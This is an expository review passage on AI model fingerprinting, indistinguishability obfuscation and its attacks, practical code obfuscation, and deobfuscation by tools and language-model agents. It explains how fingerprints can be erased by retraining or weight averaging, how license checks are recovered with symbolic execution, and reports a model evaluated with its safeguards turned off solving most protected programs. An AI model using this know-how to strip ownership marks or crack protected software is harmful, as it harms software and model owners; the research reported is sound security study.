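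Ordinary further training is less of a threat, though the results conflict. It removed none of the fingerprints that Fu and colleagues tested, including those of the Chain&Hash scheme. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints mostly survived both further training and storing the weights with fewer digits. But in *KinGuard*'s (2026) experiments, two passes through a training set erased Chain&Hash fingerprints entirely. Survival probably depends a good deal on how the developer trained the fingerprint in and what the new owner trains the model to do.

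Keeping the questions secret does help against retraining. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), an attacker who had obtained half of the fingerprints could train the model until none of those worked, but this didn't reliably remove the other half. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found much the same for a fingerprint that occurs naturally in the model's computations. Attackers who knew the whole method could suppress it on their own test questions, but it stayed above the threshold for a match on the owner's private questions. *iSeal* (2025) goes further and keeps part of the fingerprint in a separate encoder that only the owner holds, because a thief controls both the weights and how the model runs.

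Most of these fingerprints identify the model's owner and can be the same in every copy. A mark that identifies the buyer has to differ between copies, and buyers can exploit this by combining their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how two customers with copies of an image generator can average the two sets of weights. With existing methods, the resulting model's fingerprint doesn't reliably match either customer's. The proposed defense is meant to make the averaged model useless, not to trace the customers afterwards.

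## Building indistinguishability obfuscation and running it

The protected demo and the published encryption program both need an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO). For twelve years after Barak and colleagues defined iO, nobody could propose one. Garg and colleagues published the first candidate in 2013, and other cryptographers soon broke the mathematical tools it relied on. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built iO from assumptions that cryptographers take seriously, although a large quantum computer would break one of them. Nobody has run any version on a program of useful size.

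### The 2013 candidate

Garg and colleagues started with shallow circuits, whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that any such circuit can be turned into a branching program made of matrices. Each step of the program corresponds to one input bit and has two matrices, one for each value of the bit. The holder picks the matrix that matches the input at each step and multiplies the chosen matrices in order. The product is the identity matrix I if the circuit outputs 0, and another fixed matrix if it outputs 1.

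An AND gate takes four steps. It needs two matrices A and B for which ABA⁻¹B⁻¹ is not I.

| Step | Bit read | Matrix if the bit is 0 | Matrix if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | I | A |
| 2 | x₂ | I | B |
| 3 | x₁ | I | A⁻¹ |
| 4 | x₂ | I | B⁻¹ |

If both bits are 1, the product is ABA⁻¹B⁻¹. If x₁ is 0, only B and B⁻¹ remain, and they cancel. If x₂ is 0, only A and A⁻¹ remain, and they also cancel. Each further layer of gates can multiply the number of steps by four, so a circuit with ten layers may need 4^10 steps, or about a million.

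To hide the matrices, the obfuscator multiplies each one by a random matrix R and the next one by R⁻¹, so the random matrices cancel in the full product. But the holder has both matrices for every step and can use different values for the same bit in different steps. In the AND program, using x₁ = 1 in step 1, x₁ = 0 in step 3 and x₂ = 1 throughout gives ABB⁻¹ = A, which no honest run produces. Garg and colleagues added random factors that cancel only if the holder keeps each bit's value the same throughout. They then hid every number in the matrices with a *multilinear map*.

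A common way to hide a number a is to publish g^a, computed modulo a large prime or with the corresponding arithmetic on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add hidden numbers, because g^a · g^b = g^(a+b), but nobody knows how to multiply them. Some elliptic curves have a *pairing*, which allows a single multiplication by turning g^a and g^b into h^(ab), where h belongs to a different group that has no pairing of its own. A multilinear map would allow many multiplications and then a test of whether the result is zero, which is just enough to run the matrix program and read its one-bit answer.

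For larger programs, Garg and colleagues used fully homomorphic encryption. The vendor publishes the program in encrypted form, and the holder runs it on an input of their choice to get an encrypted output. Only a small program that contains the decryption key then needs to be obfuscated. The holder could use this decryptor to recover the vendor's program if it accepted any encrypted data, so it decrypts an output only when given a valid proof that the output came from running the encrypted program on some input. The vendor encrypts the program under two keys, for the same reason that Alice's correspondents encrypted each message twice.

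In *MachinaIO*, their proposal for a practical obfuscator, Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi still give this design as a reason for optimism. The obfuscator only has to handle decryption and proof checking, however large the hidden program is, and both have become much faster since 2013.

### Attacks on multilinear maps

Nobody had a multilinear map with a proof of security. The candidates hid each number under random noise, and their zero test checked whether the final result was small. Even a small result depended on the map's secrets, and in 2015 Cheon and colleagues combined many such results to recover the secrets of one candidate map.

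Miles, Sahai and Zhandry attacked obfuscators directly in 2016. They found two equivalent programs and a polynomial that equals zero on the test results of one obfuscated program but not on those of the other. One such pair is enough to refute an iO scheme. In 2017, Chen, Gentry and Halevi extended the attack to the 2013 candidate, for programs with a particular structure.

At least one multilinear map, proposed by Ma and Zhandry in 2018, may still be unbroken. Montgomery and Patranabis (2025) built iO on it in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Ring Key-Homomorphic Weak PRFs* and know of no attack that breaks it. Their construction requires a pseudorandom function F with an unusual property. Given F(k₁, x) and F(k₂, x), anyone can compute the function's value at x under the sum or the product of the two keys. Like a multilinear map, this allows arithmetic on hidden numbers.

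### Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction

Jain, Lin and Sahai avoided multilinear maps. They built a form of *functional encryption*, in which the holder of a key for a function f can compute f(x) from an encryption of x but learns nothing else about x. Similarly, Bob's program shows him only Alice's travel messages.

In 2015 Ananth and Jain, and independently Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan, showed how to turn functional encryption into iO. Suppose the hidden program C takes L-bit inputs. The vendor publishes an encryption of C with an empty input, a key for each of the L input positions, and a final key. The first key produces two new encryptions, one of C with the input 0 and one of C with the input 1. The holder keeps the one that matches the first bit of their input x and applies the second key to it. After L rounds they have an encryption of C together with all of x, and the final key computes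 C(x). The vendor therefore needs to publish only L + 1 keys for the holder to run C on any of the 2^L possible inputs.

Jain, Lin and Sahai's 2020 proof relies on four assumptions.

- The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption behind Canetti's password check, that g^a and g^b don't help anyone recognize g^(ab), also holds on suitable elliptic curves with a pairing.
- Learning with errors (LWE) is hard, which means that nobody can feasibly distinguish slightly inaccurate linear equations from random ones.
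- Linear equations modulo a large prime also look random if most of them are exact and a small fraction are completely wrong. Cryptographers call this *learning parity with noise*.
- A pseudorandom generator can be so simple that each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, say five, and still produce noticeably more bits than it takes in. It might stretch 10,000 bits to about 63,000.

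The construction arranges the calculation so that it never needs to multiply more than two hidden numbers together, and a pairing can multiply two. In 2022 the same three researchers published a version that doesn't need LWE.

Cryptographers had studied all four assumptions for other reasons, so breaking this obfuscator would also solve a problem that resisted earlier attempts. The 2013 candidate came with no such assurance. But the assumptions have to hold even against attackers that run for time up to 2^(n^ε), for some ε greater than 0, because the proof goes through all 2^L inputs one at a time and an attacker may gain a tiny advantage at each step. For lattice schemes with the same problem, Suegami and Bottazzi write that some parameters would have to grow on the order of 2^L for the proof to apply. They planned to ignore this until they had a product to release, because smaller parameters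 don't by themselves enable an attack.

A quantum computer running Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm could find a from g^a, which would break the pairing assumption. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026) states that nobody knows how to build iO that resists quantum computers from well-founded assumptions. This matters for anything a vendor wants to keep secret for decades, because the holder can store the obfuscated program until such a computer is available.

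### Lattice candidates

Most attempts at quantum-resistant iO use lattice problems such as LWE. In a common design, the vendor publishes a homomorphically encrypted program along with a *hint* that decrypts its outputs and nothing else. The hint depends on the secret key, so it may leak part of the key. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) reports that earlier proposals either lacked a self-contained assumption or relied on a new one that somebody later attacked. Cini and colleagues choose the hint at random from a public bell-shaped distribution, requiring only that it decrypt correctly. They still need a new assumption, Equivocal LWE, and they name targets for cryptanalysts to attack.

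*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces the repeated encryption of the 2015 method with matrix multiplication. The vendor publishes two matrices for each input position, much as in Wichs and Zirdelis's compute-and-compare scheme. The holder starts with a published vector and multiplies it by the matrix that matches each bit of their input. The result encodes the input together with the encrypted program. For 64-bit inputs, 128 matrices are enough for 2^64 different encodings. The holder then does the homomorphic computation and the decryption inside the encoding, and uses another published matrix to remove the final mask.

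A different secret masks each encoding. If every encoding used the same secret s, the holder could subtract one input's encoding from another's, which would cancel most of the mask and expose s. Diamond iO multiplies s by a secret matrix for each input bit, so no two inputs share a product.

This core construction protects only programs whose outputs look random. To obfuscate an ordinary program C, the vendor obfuscates a program that outputs C(x) ⊕ H(x), where H is a hash function. The holder computes H(x) and XORs it with the output to recover C(x). The proof treats H as an idealized function, as Lynn and colleagues' proof for password checks does.

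The security proof also assumes *evasive LWE*. Suppose an attacker has s·B with small errors added, and a matrix K with small entries for which B·K = P. The attacker can multiply the two to get approximately s·P. Evasive LWE is the assumption that K is useful for nothing else, meaning that if s·B and s·P, each with errors added, look random together, then s·B with errors added still looks random to an attacker who has K.

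In 2025 Hsieh, Jain and Lin, and separately Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, published attacks on the version of evasive LWE that Diamond iO uses, in which whoever chooses P keeps some random choices secret. As in the attacks on multilinear maps, the attacker cancels everything except the errors and then studies what remains. The attacks apply to a 2024 functional encryption scheme whose ideas Diamond iO borrows. Suegami's *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (2025) proposed either rounding intermediate results or fixing an honestly designed pseudorandom function in advance. These changes stop the known attacks, but evasive LWE is still not a well-tested assumption.

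Diamond iO needs another new assumption, *all-product LWE*, that the encodings of all 2^L inputs look random even though their secrets are products of the same few matrices. Suegami could derive this from ordinary LWE for one part of the published data but not for the other.

Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that all current lattice candidates use non-standard assumptions, many of which have been broken. To narrow the problem, they proved that, assuming a strong form of LWE, an obfuscator that works only for pseudorandom functions can be turned into one for all circuits. Bitansky and colleagues' impossibility result for pseudorandom functions doesn't rule out such an obfuscator, because that result concerns virtual black-box security and this obfuscator need only make the obfuscations of two such functions indistinguishable.

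### Assumptions that a referee can check

Another weakness of evasive LWE is that it isn't *falsifiable*. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient referee can play a game against an attacker and determine whether the attacker has broken it. LWE is falsifiable, because the referee can present either noisy equations or random numbers and ask the attacker which they are. With evasive LWE, the referee would first have to check that the data in the assumption's premise look random, and no efficient test can establish that.

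iO isn't falsifiable either. A referee would have to check that the attacker's two programs agree on every input. Jain, Lin and Sahai nevertheless based it on falsifiable assumptions.

Barhoush and colleagues showed in August 2026 that this probably can't be done in a similar way for *quantum* iO, which obfuscates programs that run on quantum computers. They considered proofs that use any successful attacker as a component for breaking some falsifiable assumption. They described an attacker with unlimited computing power that breaks the scheme, and an efficient imitation that the rest of the proof can't distinguish from it. If the proof worked with the unlimited attacker, it would work with the imitation too. The whole procedure would then break the assumption efficiently, so the assumption would be false.

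The theorem applies only to proofs in which the attacker receives only ordinary, honestly generated encrypted messages, all at once and at the same security level. It also depends on a conjecture about which quantum problems can be verified in a two-message exchange, and it doesn't cover obfuscators whose output is a quantum state.

None of this is evidence that ordinary software or model weights can't be hidden, since both are programs for classical computers. Barhoush and colleagues explain that their method can't extend to such programs, even when the attacker has a quantum computer. Researchers have neither constructed obfuscation for classical programs against quantum attackers from standard assumptions nor proved that doing so is impossible.

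### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, AI systems began to produce results that bear on these assumptions. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model had found the results. One of the four papers gives a faster quantum attack on *structured* lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make encryption more efficient.

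CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, puts the attack's running time at roughly n^(log n) for the simplest such lattices, where n is the size of each structured block. For current encryption standards, where n is 256, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations. Anthropic reported no faster attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG takes the other results as evidence in favor of unstructured lattices.

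The attack affects some lattice obfuscators more than others. The Diamond iO paper assumes ordinary LWE, which has no such structure, but its developers planned to use a structured version in their first implementation for speed. Cini and colleagues use NTRU, another structured problem. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises reassessing the strength of a signature standard that depends on NTRU, and the same advice seems sensible for an obfuscator. The attack gains most when n is large, and homomorphic encryption often uses values in the thousands or tens of thousands. Claims that these structured schemes resist quantum computers are therefore weaker than they were in October.

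Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that OpenAI's models had also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time exponential in the number of variables. CIRG mentions attacks on structured lattices that use this result and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks don't contradict the strong assumptions behind iO, which require security only against attackers with time 2^(n^ε), where ε can be small. A running time just below exponential is much longer than that.

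The weaknesses that US agencies announced on December 2 could matter more. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had found flaws in the mathematics of some cryptography in current use. The companies didn't name the affected systems, but said the flaws were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect the new quantum-resistant standards. Tsai (2026) collected early reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

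Pairings also use elliptic curves, so Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction may be at risk. If an ordinary computer can now find a from g^a in polynomial time on every suitable curve, their pairing assumption is false and the proof no longer establishes the obfuscator's security. A more limited speedup might only require larger curves. The strong assumption already has to allow for such a speedup, because a pairing turns the elliptic-curve problem into one about ordinary powers, which mathematicians have long been able to solve in less than exponential time. Outsiders can't tell which case applies until the companies say more.

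### Running an obfuscator

Daniel Apon and three co-authors wrote the first implementation in 2014, using the multilinear-map approach. Obfuscating a check for a 16-bit password took hours on a 32-core machine and produced a file of about 31 gigabytes. A table of all 65,536 outputs would take 8 kilobytes. Such a table is also a canonical form of the program, so it satisfies the definition of iO perfectly.

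They also published a 25-gigabyte obfuscated program with a 14-bit secret as a challenge. Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues found the secret in 19 minutes on 21 PCs. A 14-bit secret has only 16,384 possible values, and they found a quick way to test them all without breaking the multilinear map.

In 2015, Sebastian Banescu and co-authors reported a much worse estimate for a circuit that multiplies two two-bit numbers. They estimated about 10^27 years on one processor and 20 zettabytes (2 × 10^22 bytes) of memory. The multiplication table has 16 rows and fits into 8 bytes. The two estimates are for different methods, because Apon's team had used later shortcuts that make the matrix programs much shorter.

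The obfuscators with better security proofs are no faster. Vitalik Buterin estimates that the schemes with conservative assumptions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. Much of that time comes from the 2015 method of turning functional encryption into iO, which runs a whole encryption inside a decryption in each round. Diamond iO uses matrix products to speed up this transformation. In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Suegami and colleagues estimate that it becomes at least 2^118 times faster.

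Making the transformation step 2^118 times faster makes the whole evaluation only about 330 times faster, by a rough calculation. Suegami and colleagues estimate that the transformation now takes less than 10^(−31) percent of the total running time, T. At face value, these figures mean that the new transformation takes 10^(−33) T and the old one would take 2^118 ≈ 3.3 × 10^35 times as long, or about 330 T. Nearly all of T is functional-encryption decryption, which both methods need, so making the transformation free would save nothing noticeable. The factor of 330 is only a rough illustration because both the speedup and the percentage are bounds on estimates, not measurements of a complete run.

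Suegami listed the limits of the team's software in 2025.

- Its homomorphic computation handled only linear operations, which can't express most programs.
- The team had found that its first pseudorandom function couldn't be proved secure.
- The software encrypted a built-in key instead of a whole circuit.
- It left out the hash step that turns the core construction into full iO.
- Its parameters might have been too optimistic about security.

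The team had implemented the new method of inserting input bits exactly as in the theory, but the software accepted only a few input bits. The decryptor from the 2013 design needs many more because it has to read a proof. Suegami and Bottazzi put a lattice-based proof at more than 10 kilobytes, or over 80,000 bits.

PSE, the Ethereum Foundation research group that hosts the Machina iO project, aimed in its roadmap to obfuscate and run a program with at least 64 input bits by the end of September 2026. The roadmap described this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale" and was marked 10 percent complete in May. By August 25, PSE had posted no 64-bit result, and its newest article on obfuscation, from May, was about decryption keys for homomorphic encryption. The team may have met the goal in the remaining five weeks, but there is no public evidence that it did.

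### The C-17 demonstration

In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first practical demonstration of iO, with very small overheads. They obfuscated C-17, a circuit from a standard set for testing chip-design software. C-17 has six gates, five inputs and two outputs.

C-17's five inputs allow only 32 combinations, so a complete table of its outputs has 32 rows of two bits and takes up 8 bytes. Publishing that table achieves perfect iO with no cryptography. Anyone who can run the circuit can build the table instantly with 32 queries, so the circuit's behavior contains no secret to protect. A convincing demonstration would need a circuit with too many inputs to tabulate. Saha and colleagues argue that their method extends to all circuits, but their argument doesn't establish what resources it would need for a circuit that large.

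Their method also depends on tamper-proof hardware that stores a secret key. The holder of the obfuscated circuit can't read this key, whereas ordinary iO must remain secure when the attacker has everything. Their proof relies on heuristic assumptions about the scrambling networks inside block ciphers. The result may be useful for protecting circuits with hardware, but it doesn't demonstrate iO as Barak and colleagues defined it.

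### Local mixing

Some researchers no longer try to reduce security to a mathematical problem. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes *local mixing*, which uses neither lattices nor elliptic curves. The obfuscator first makes the circuit reversible, so that its inputs can be recovered from its outputs. It then adds junk gates, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that compute the same thing. Other steps prepare the circuit so that its original structure isn't visible after the mixing.

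Designers of hash functions similarly have no proof that their functions are secure, and trust them because decades of attacks have failed. The researchers behind local mixing hope to go through the same process in a few years, with AI systems helping to find attacks. Buterin calls it a "wild and risky bet", since many earlier attempts to hide keys in scrambled code have failed. A failed attack on one version would be some evidence that it is secure, but much weaker evidence than a proof that breaking it requires solving a well-studied problem.

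## A program scrambled by a practical obfuscator

No usable obfuscator has a security proof yet, so software vendors use tools that disguise a program's code with a set of transformations. Nobody has proved that any of these transformations is secure. Obfuscator-LLVM adds them to an open-source compiler, Tigress is a research tool for C programs, and VMProtect and Themida are commercial products. Vendors hope that attackers will need a long time to undo the transformations.

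### Disguising a license check

Suppose a program unlocks when the user enters the right key. It keeps a running total h, which starts at 0. For each character of the key, it multiplies h by 128 and adds the character's numeric code. It unlocks if the final total is 809,267. The characters of the key "123" have the codes 49, 50 and 51, so h becomes 49, then 49 × 128 + 50 = 6,322, then 6,322 × 128 + 51 = 809,267. *Code Obfuscation Against Symbolic Execution Attacks* (Banescu, Collberg and colleagues, 2016) uses almost the same check as an example. Anyone who can read the code can find the key by dividing 809,267 by 128 twice and keeping the two remainders and the final quotient.

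*Control-flow flattening* hides the order of the steps. In the original code, an analyst can see a loop that multiplies and adds until the characters run out, followed by a comparison. The obfuscator cuts the code into pieces, gives each piece an arbitrary number and puts them inside one large loop. Each piece ends by storing the number of the piece to run next, and a dispatcher at the top of the loop jumps to that piece. A flow chart of the result shows many pieces around a dispatcher but not the order in which they run.

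*Opaque predicates* are conditions that look as if they could be true or false, although their result is fixed in advance. For example, n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n, because one of two neighboring numbers is always even. The obfuscator can insert the test "is n(n + 1) even?" before the comparison, with the real code on the "yes" side and junk on the "no" side. The junk never runs, but an analyst who doesn't realize the condition is always true has to study it too. Obfuscator-LLVM's name for this technique is *bogus control flow*.

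*Mixed Boolean-arithmetic* (MBA) expressions combine ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. One identity is

x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2(x AND y).

In binary, x ⊕ y has a 1 wherever exactly one of the two numbers does, so it is their sum without the carries. The carries come from x AND y, which has a 1 wherever both numbers do, and it is doubled because a carry moves one place to the left. For x = 13 (1101 in binary) and y = 11 (1011), x ⊕ y is 0110, or 6, and x AND y is 1001, or 9. So (x ⊕ y) + 2(x AND y) is 6 + 2 × 9 = 24, the same as 13 + 11.

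The obfuscator can then disguise parts of the new expression. It can replace x ⊕ y with (x OR y) − (x AND y), where OR gives a 1 in each bit position where at least one number has a 1. In the example, this is 15 − 9 = 6. After 20 or 30 such replacements, someone reading the license check would not recognize the addition.

*Virtualization* replaces the processor's instructions with invented ones. For example, 17 might mean "multiply" and 203 "add". The obfuscator translates the license check into a list of these numbers, called *bytecode*, and adds an interpreter that looks up and runs a short routine, called a *handler*, for each number. Tigress invents a new random instruction set each time. An analyst's usual tools show only the interpreter, so the analyst has to work out the invented instructions before reading the check. VMProtect, Themida and most copy protection for games rely on this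 method, according to *Loki* (Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues, 2022).

Virtualized code runs very slowly. Schloegel and colleagues applied the two commercial products to five cryptographic programs, which then ran 203 to 2,524 times slower on the fastest settings and 2,428 to 15,411 times slower on the strongest. Vendors therefore tend to protect only small, sensitive parts of a program. Schloegel and colleagues used their own obfuscator, Loki, on the function that decrypts DVD keys in the media player VLC. The function took 318 times as long, but VLC calls it only at startup, so the user waited less than a millisecond longer.

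### How analysts undo the disguises

Some deobfuscation needs only ordinary compiler optimizations, such as deleting instructions whose results are never used and combining constants, so that adding 32 and then 16 becomes adding 48. Schloegel and colleagues found that deleting unused instructions halved the size of VMProtect's and Themida's handlers, even at the strongest settings.

*Symbolic execution* runs a program with unknowns in place of the input. For a three-character key with codes a, b and c, the license check ends with h = (128a + b) × 128 + c. Whenever the program can go two ways, the tool follows both and records the condition for each. To reach the unlocking code, the key must satisfy

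(128a + b) × 128 + c = 809,267.

The tool passes this equation to a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of conditions, and gets back 49, 50 and 51. Nobody has to understand the flattened loop, because the dispatcher's jumps don't add any conditions on the key. The tool can ignore opaque predicates once the solver finds that one branch of each is impossible.

A vendor could make the equation much harder to solve by checking a cryptographic hash of the key instead of the key itself, as a password check does, because solvers have trouble inverting such functions. But Banescu and colleagues note that hash functions are easy to recognize in code, so an attacker can find the check and disable it. They expect flattening and similar techniques to resist tampering better, because these techniques hide where the check is, but they didn't test this.

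In *program synthesis*, the analyst runs a handler on random numbers and searches for a short formula that gives the same results, so it doesn't matter how the code looks. If the inputs (2, 2), (10, 13) and (16, 3) give 4, 23 and 19, the handler probably computes x + y. A solver can then check whether the formula and the handler agree on every input. *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation* (2021) describes this approach as immune, in principle, to the complexity of the code. A handler that computes something simple is learnable, like the insurer's premium formula, so an obfuscator can't protect it from this attack.

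Longer formulas are harder to find. With three variables and six possible operations, Schloegel and colleagues count 54 formulas that use one operation, 17,496 that use three and 314,928 that use four.

### Tests with automatic tools

Banescu and colleagues generated more than 5,000 C programs with a check like the one above. Each program computes a random function of its input and prints a message if the result equals a stored number. They obfuscated the function in five ways with Tigress and measured how much longer two symbolic-execution tools, KLEE and angr, took to find an accepted input.

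| Disguise | Median slowdown, KLEE | Median slowdown, angr |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden constants | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Opaque predicates | 0.97 | 1.72 |
| More complicated arithmetic | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Flattening | 1.15 | 3.77 |
| Virtualization | 1.53 | 7.32 |

Virtualization, which can make a program thousands of times slower for its users, made the attack with KLEE only about one and a half times slower. The figures somewhat understate the protection, because they include only programs that the tools solved within an hour. KLEE also had an advantage over a real attacker, because it worked from the intermediate code that a compiler produces from the source.

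Mapping a whole program takes an attacker more work. In a separate test on 48 programs of 11 to 24 lines, Banescu and colleagues used KLEE to find inputs that reach every part of the code. Flattening raised the number of queries KLEE sent to its solver about a hundredfold, and virtualizing a program twice also slowed KLEE greatly. They concluded that symbolic execution could still break every obfuscation they tried, with varying effort.

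None of the obfuscations added a branch that depends on the input. Banescu and colleagues therefore suggested testing each character of the key and putting equivalent but differently written code in the two branches. With a 30-character key, symbolic execution would then have to explore 2^30 paths, or more than a billion. They also tried encrypting virtualized code with the expected input as the encryption key. On a check for the input "12345", this raised KLEE's running time from half a second to 83 minutes. This method resembles the password-locked programs of Lynn and colleagues, and short passwords are just as weak here.

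The white paper *Syntia* describes a 2017 synthesis tool that recovered 489 of 500 random expressions disguised as MBA expressions. On the arithmetic handlers of commercial virtualizers, it succeeded more than 94% of the time. Simplifying MBA expressions is NP-hard in general, so no fast method works for all of them unless P equals NP. But this is little evidence that the expressions an obfuscator makes from a short formula such as x + y are hard to simplify, and Syntia only had to find that formula.

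Schloegel and colleagues designed Loki to withstand synthesis. Each handler chains several operations together, so an analyst must guess a long formula all at once. Each handler also contains several unrelated calculations, and a key value selects which one is used. Synthesis succeeded on 19% of Loki's handlers, compared with 67% of Tigress's. In a test whose short formulas favored the attacker, symbolic execution simplified 18% of Loki's handlers and 31% of Tigress's when the attacker could watch the program run. It simplified none of Loki's handlers when the attacker could only read the code.

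Loki was a clear improvement, and it usually slowed programs less than the commercial products did. But an attack limited to one hour succeeded against nearly one in five of its handlers, so Schloegel and colleagues' description of it as resilient against all known automated attacks seems too strong.

### Potency, resilience and cost

Researchers usually judge obfuscation by criteria that Christian Collberg, Clark Thomborson and Douglas Low set out in 1997. *Potency* is how much harder the obfuscation makes the program for a person to understand. *Resilience* is how well it withstands automatic tools. *Cost* is how much slower and larger it makes the program.

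Overhead is easy to measure, but resilience depends on the tools available to attackers. Syntia, for example, made MBA expressions much less resilient, though the expressions hadn't changed. A resilience score covers only the attacks that somebody ran, whereas a proof of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) covers every efficient attack, including ones not yet invented, provided its assumptions hold. *Predicting the Resilience of Obfuscated Code Against Symbolic Execution Attacks* (Banescu, Collberg and Pretschner, 2017) assumes that an attacker with enough resources succeeds, and tries to predict how long a given attack will take.

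Measuring potency requires experiments with people. Mariano Ceccato and co-authors ran five in which students from four universities tried to understand or tamper with Java programs. Giving the variables and functions meaningless names hindered the students more than opaque predicates did. Banescu and colleagues object that such studies involve few participants, most of them students with little experience attacking obfuscated code.

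In *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017), Ceccato and other co-authors asked professional hackers to report what they had done, what they had assumed and how they had chosen their strategy, then classified the reports sentence by sentence. This gives a more realistic picture of how attackers work, but it doesn't measure how much time a particular obfuscation technique adds to an attack, which is what a vendor needs to know.

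De Sutter and colleagues reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation and found no generally accepted way to evaluate it. Attackers can reach the same goal in many ways, so a protection that stops one tool may do nothing against another.

### Language models as attackers

Language models can do the work of both the tool and the analyst. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested nine models on programs obfuscated by Obfuscator-LLVM, Tigress and a third tool, with up to six transformations applied at once. Each model received the output of a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like C, and had to write a clean version.

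The clean versions were easier to read but not always right. For code with bogus control flow, the model DeepSeek-R1 reduced a standard estimate of reading effort by 63%. However, its versions scored 69% for similarity in meaning to the original, slightly below the 71% for the unprocessed obfuscated code. DeepSeek-R1 may have simplified the code partly by removing or changing some of its behavior. The similarity score is also only an estimate, because decompiled code can't be run to check what it does.

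That test used short programs from coding contests and models that were already old in April 2026, such as GPT-4o. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs, which they kept private so that no model could recognize them. The programs average about 17,000 lines. The models worked as agents with a debugger, a decompiler and other standard tools. They could earn up to six points per program, for example by triggering hidden behaviors in a game or decoding files in an unknown format.

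Spence and colleagues also wrote 44 protection techniques, many of them more careful than the usual ones. An ordinary program checks for a debugger and stops if it finds one, but an attacker can remove that check by changing a single instruction. The new programs instead use the result of the check to calculate a decryption key. If a debugger is present, the key is wrong and the code stays encrypted, so the attacker has no yes-or-no check to remove.

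With these protections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from 4.69 points to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10. Its runs cost $3.18 per point on protected programs and $2.15 on unprotected ones. At those rates, all six points would cost about $19 with protection and $13 without.

These scores leave out the many runs in which GPT-6 Astra's safeguards made it refuse. With the safeguards off and no spending limit, it fully solved 88% of all the programs on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Spence and colleagues point out that a user would still have to work out which of the four attempts was correct. This is a problem for someone trying to understand malware, but someone trying to get past a license check can try each result.

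It is less clear how GPT-6 Astra would do against VMProtect or Themida, because the 44 techniques virtualize only the code that decrypts and starts the program, not the program itself. Some evidence suggests that models can handle small interpreters. One of the six tasks for the network programs requires working out a custom bytecode, and in the tests without safeguards GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in at least 87.5% of attempts. But a commercial virtualizer produces far more code and also disguises its handlers.

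Earlier work on virtualized code had more modest goals. In January 2026, *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation* (2026) described such code as too large and complex for conventional or AI-based analysis. Four months later, *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) reported a small language model that identifies dispatchers, handlers and other parts of the interpreter with 99.8% accuracy. After finding the handlers, an analyst still has to work out what the bytecode does.

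Models can also replace the scarce human expert. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analyzed in an earlier study. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the best of those people, and much faster. Doria and colleagues doubt that the models' strategy of fetching large amounts of code at once will work on large programs. Depending on the type of software, 1.9% to 39.1% of real programs were too long for a model that reads at most a million tokens (pieces of text) at a time, and obfuscation makes programs longer. But the agents in the test by Spence and colleagues could run the program and examine one part at a time.

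### Weak attackers and small programs

Most older evaluations used students or outdated models as attackers, which makes a protection look stronger than it is, and tested them on tiny programs, which makes the attack look easier than it is. Spence and colleagues measured the effect of program size with unprotected file compressors. GPT-5.5 fully solved all eight versions of a 1,100-line compressor, spending about $1.60 on each. It solved three of eight versions of a full-sized compressor, spending about $24 on each.

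A vendor therefore can't infer much from a report that a tool broke a 20-line program or that students failed to break one. The most informative tests use a full-sized program and the best attacker available, but their results go out of date quickly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on protected programs would have encouraged a vendor until GPT-6 Astra appeared.

Removing the names of functions and variables hinders some attackers much more than others. It lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%, much as meaningless names had hindered Ceccato's students, but GPT-6 Astra did about equally well without the names.

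### What a delay is worth

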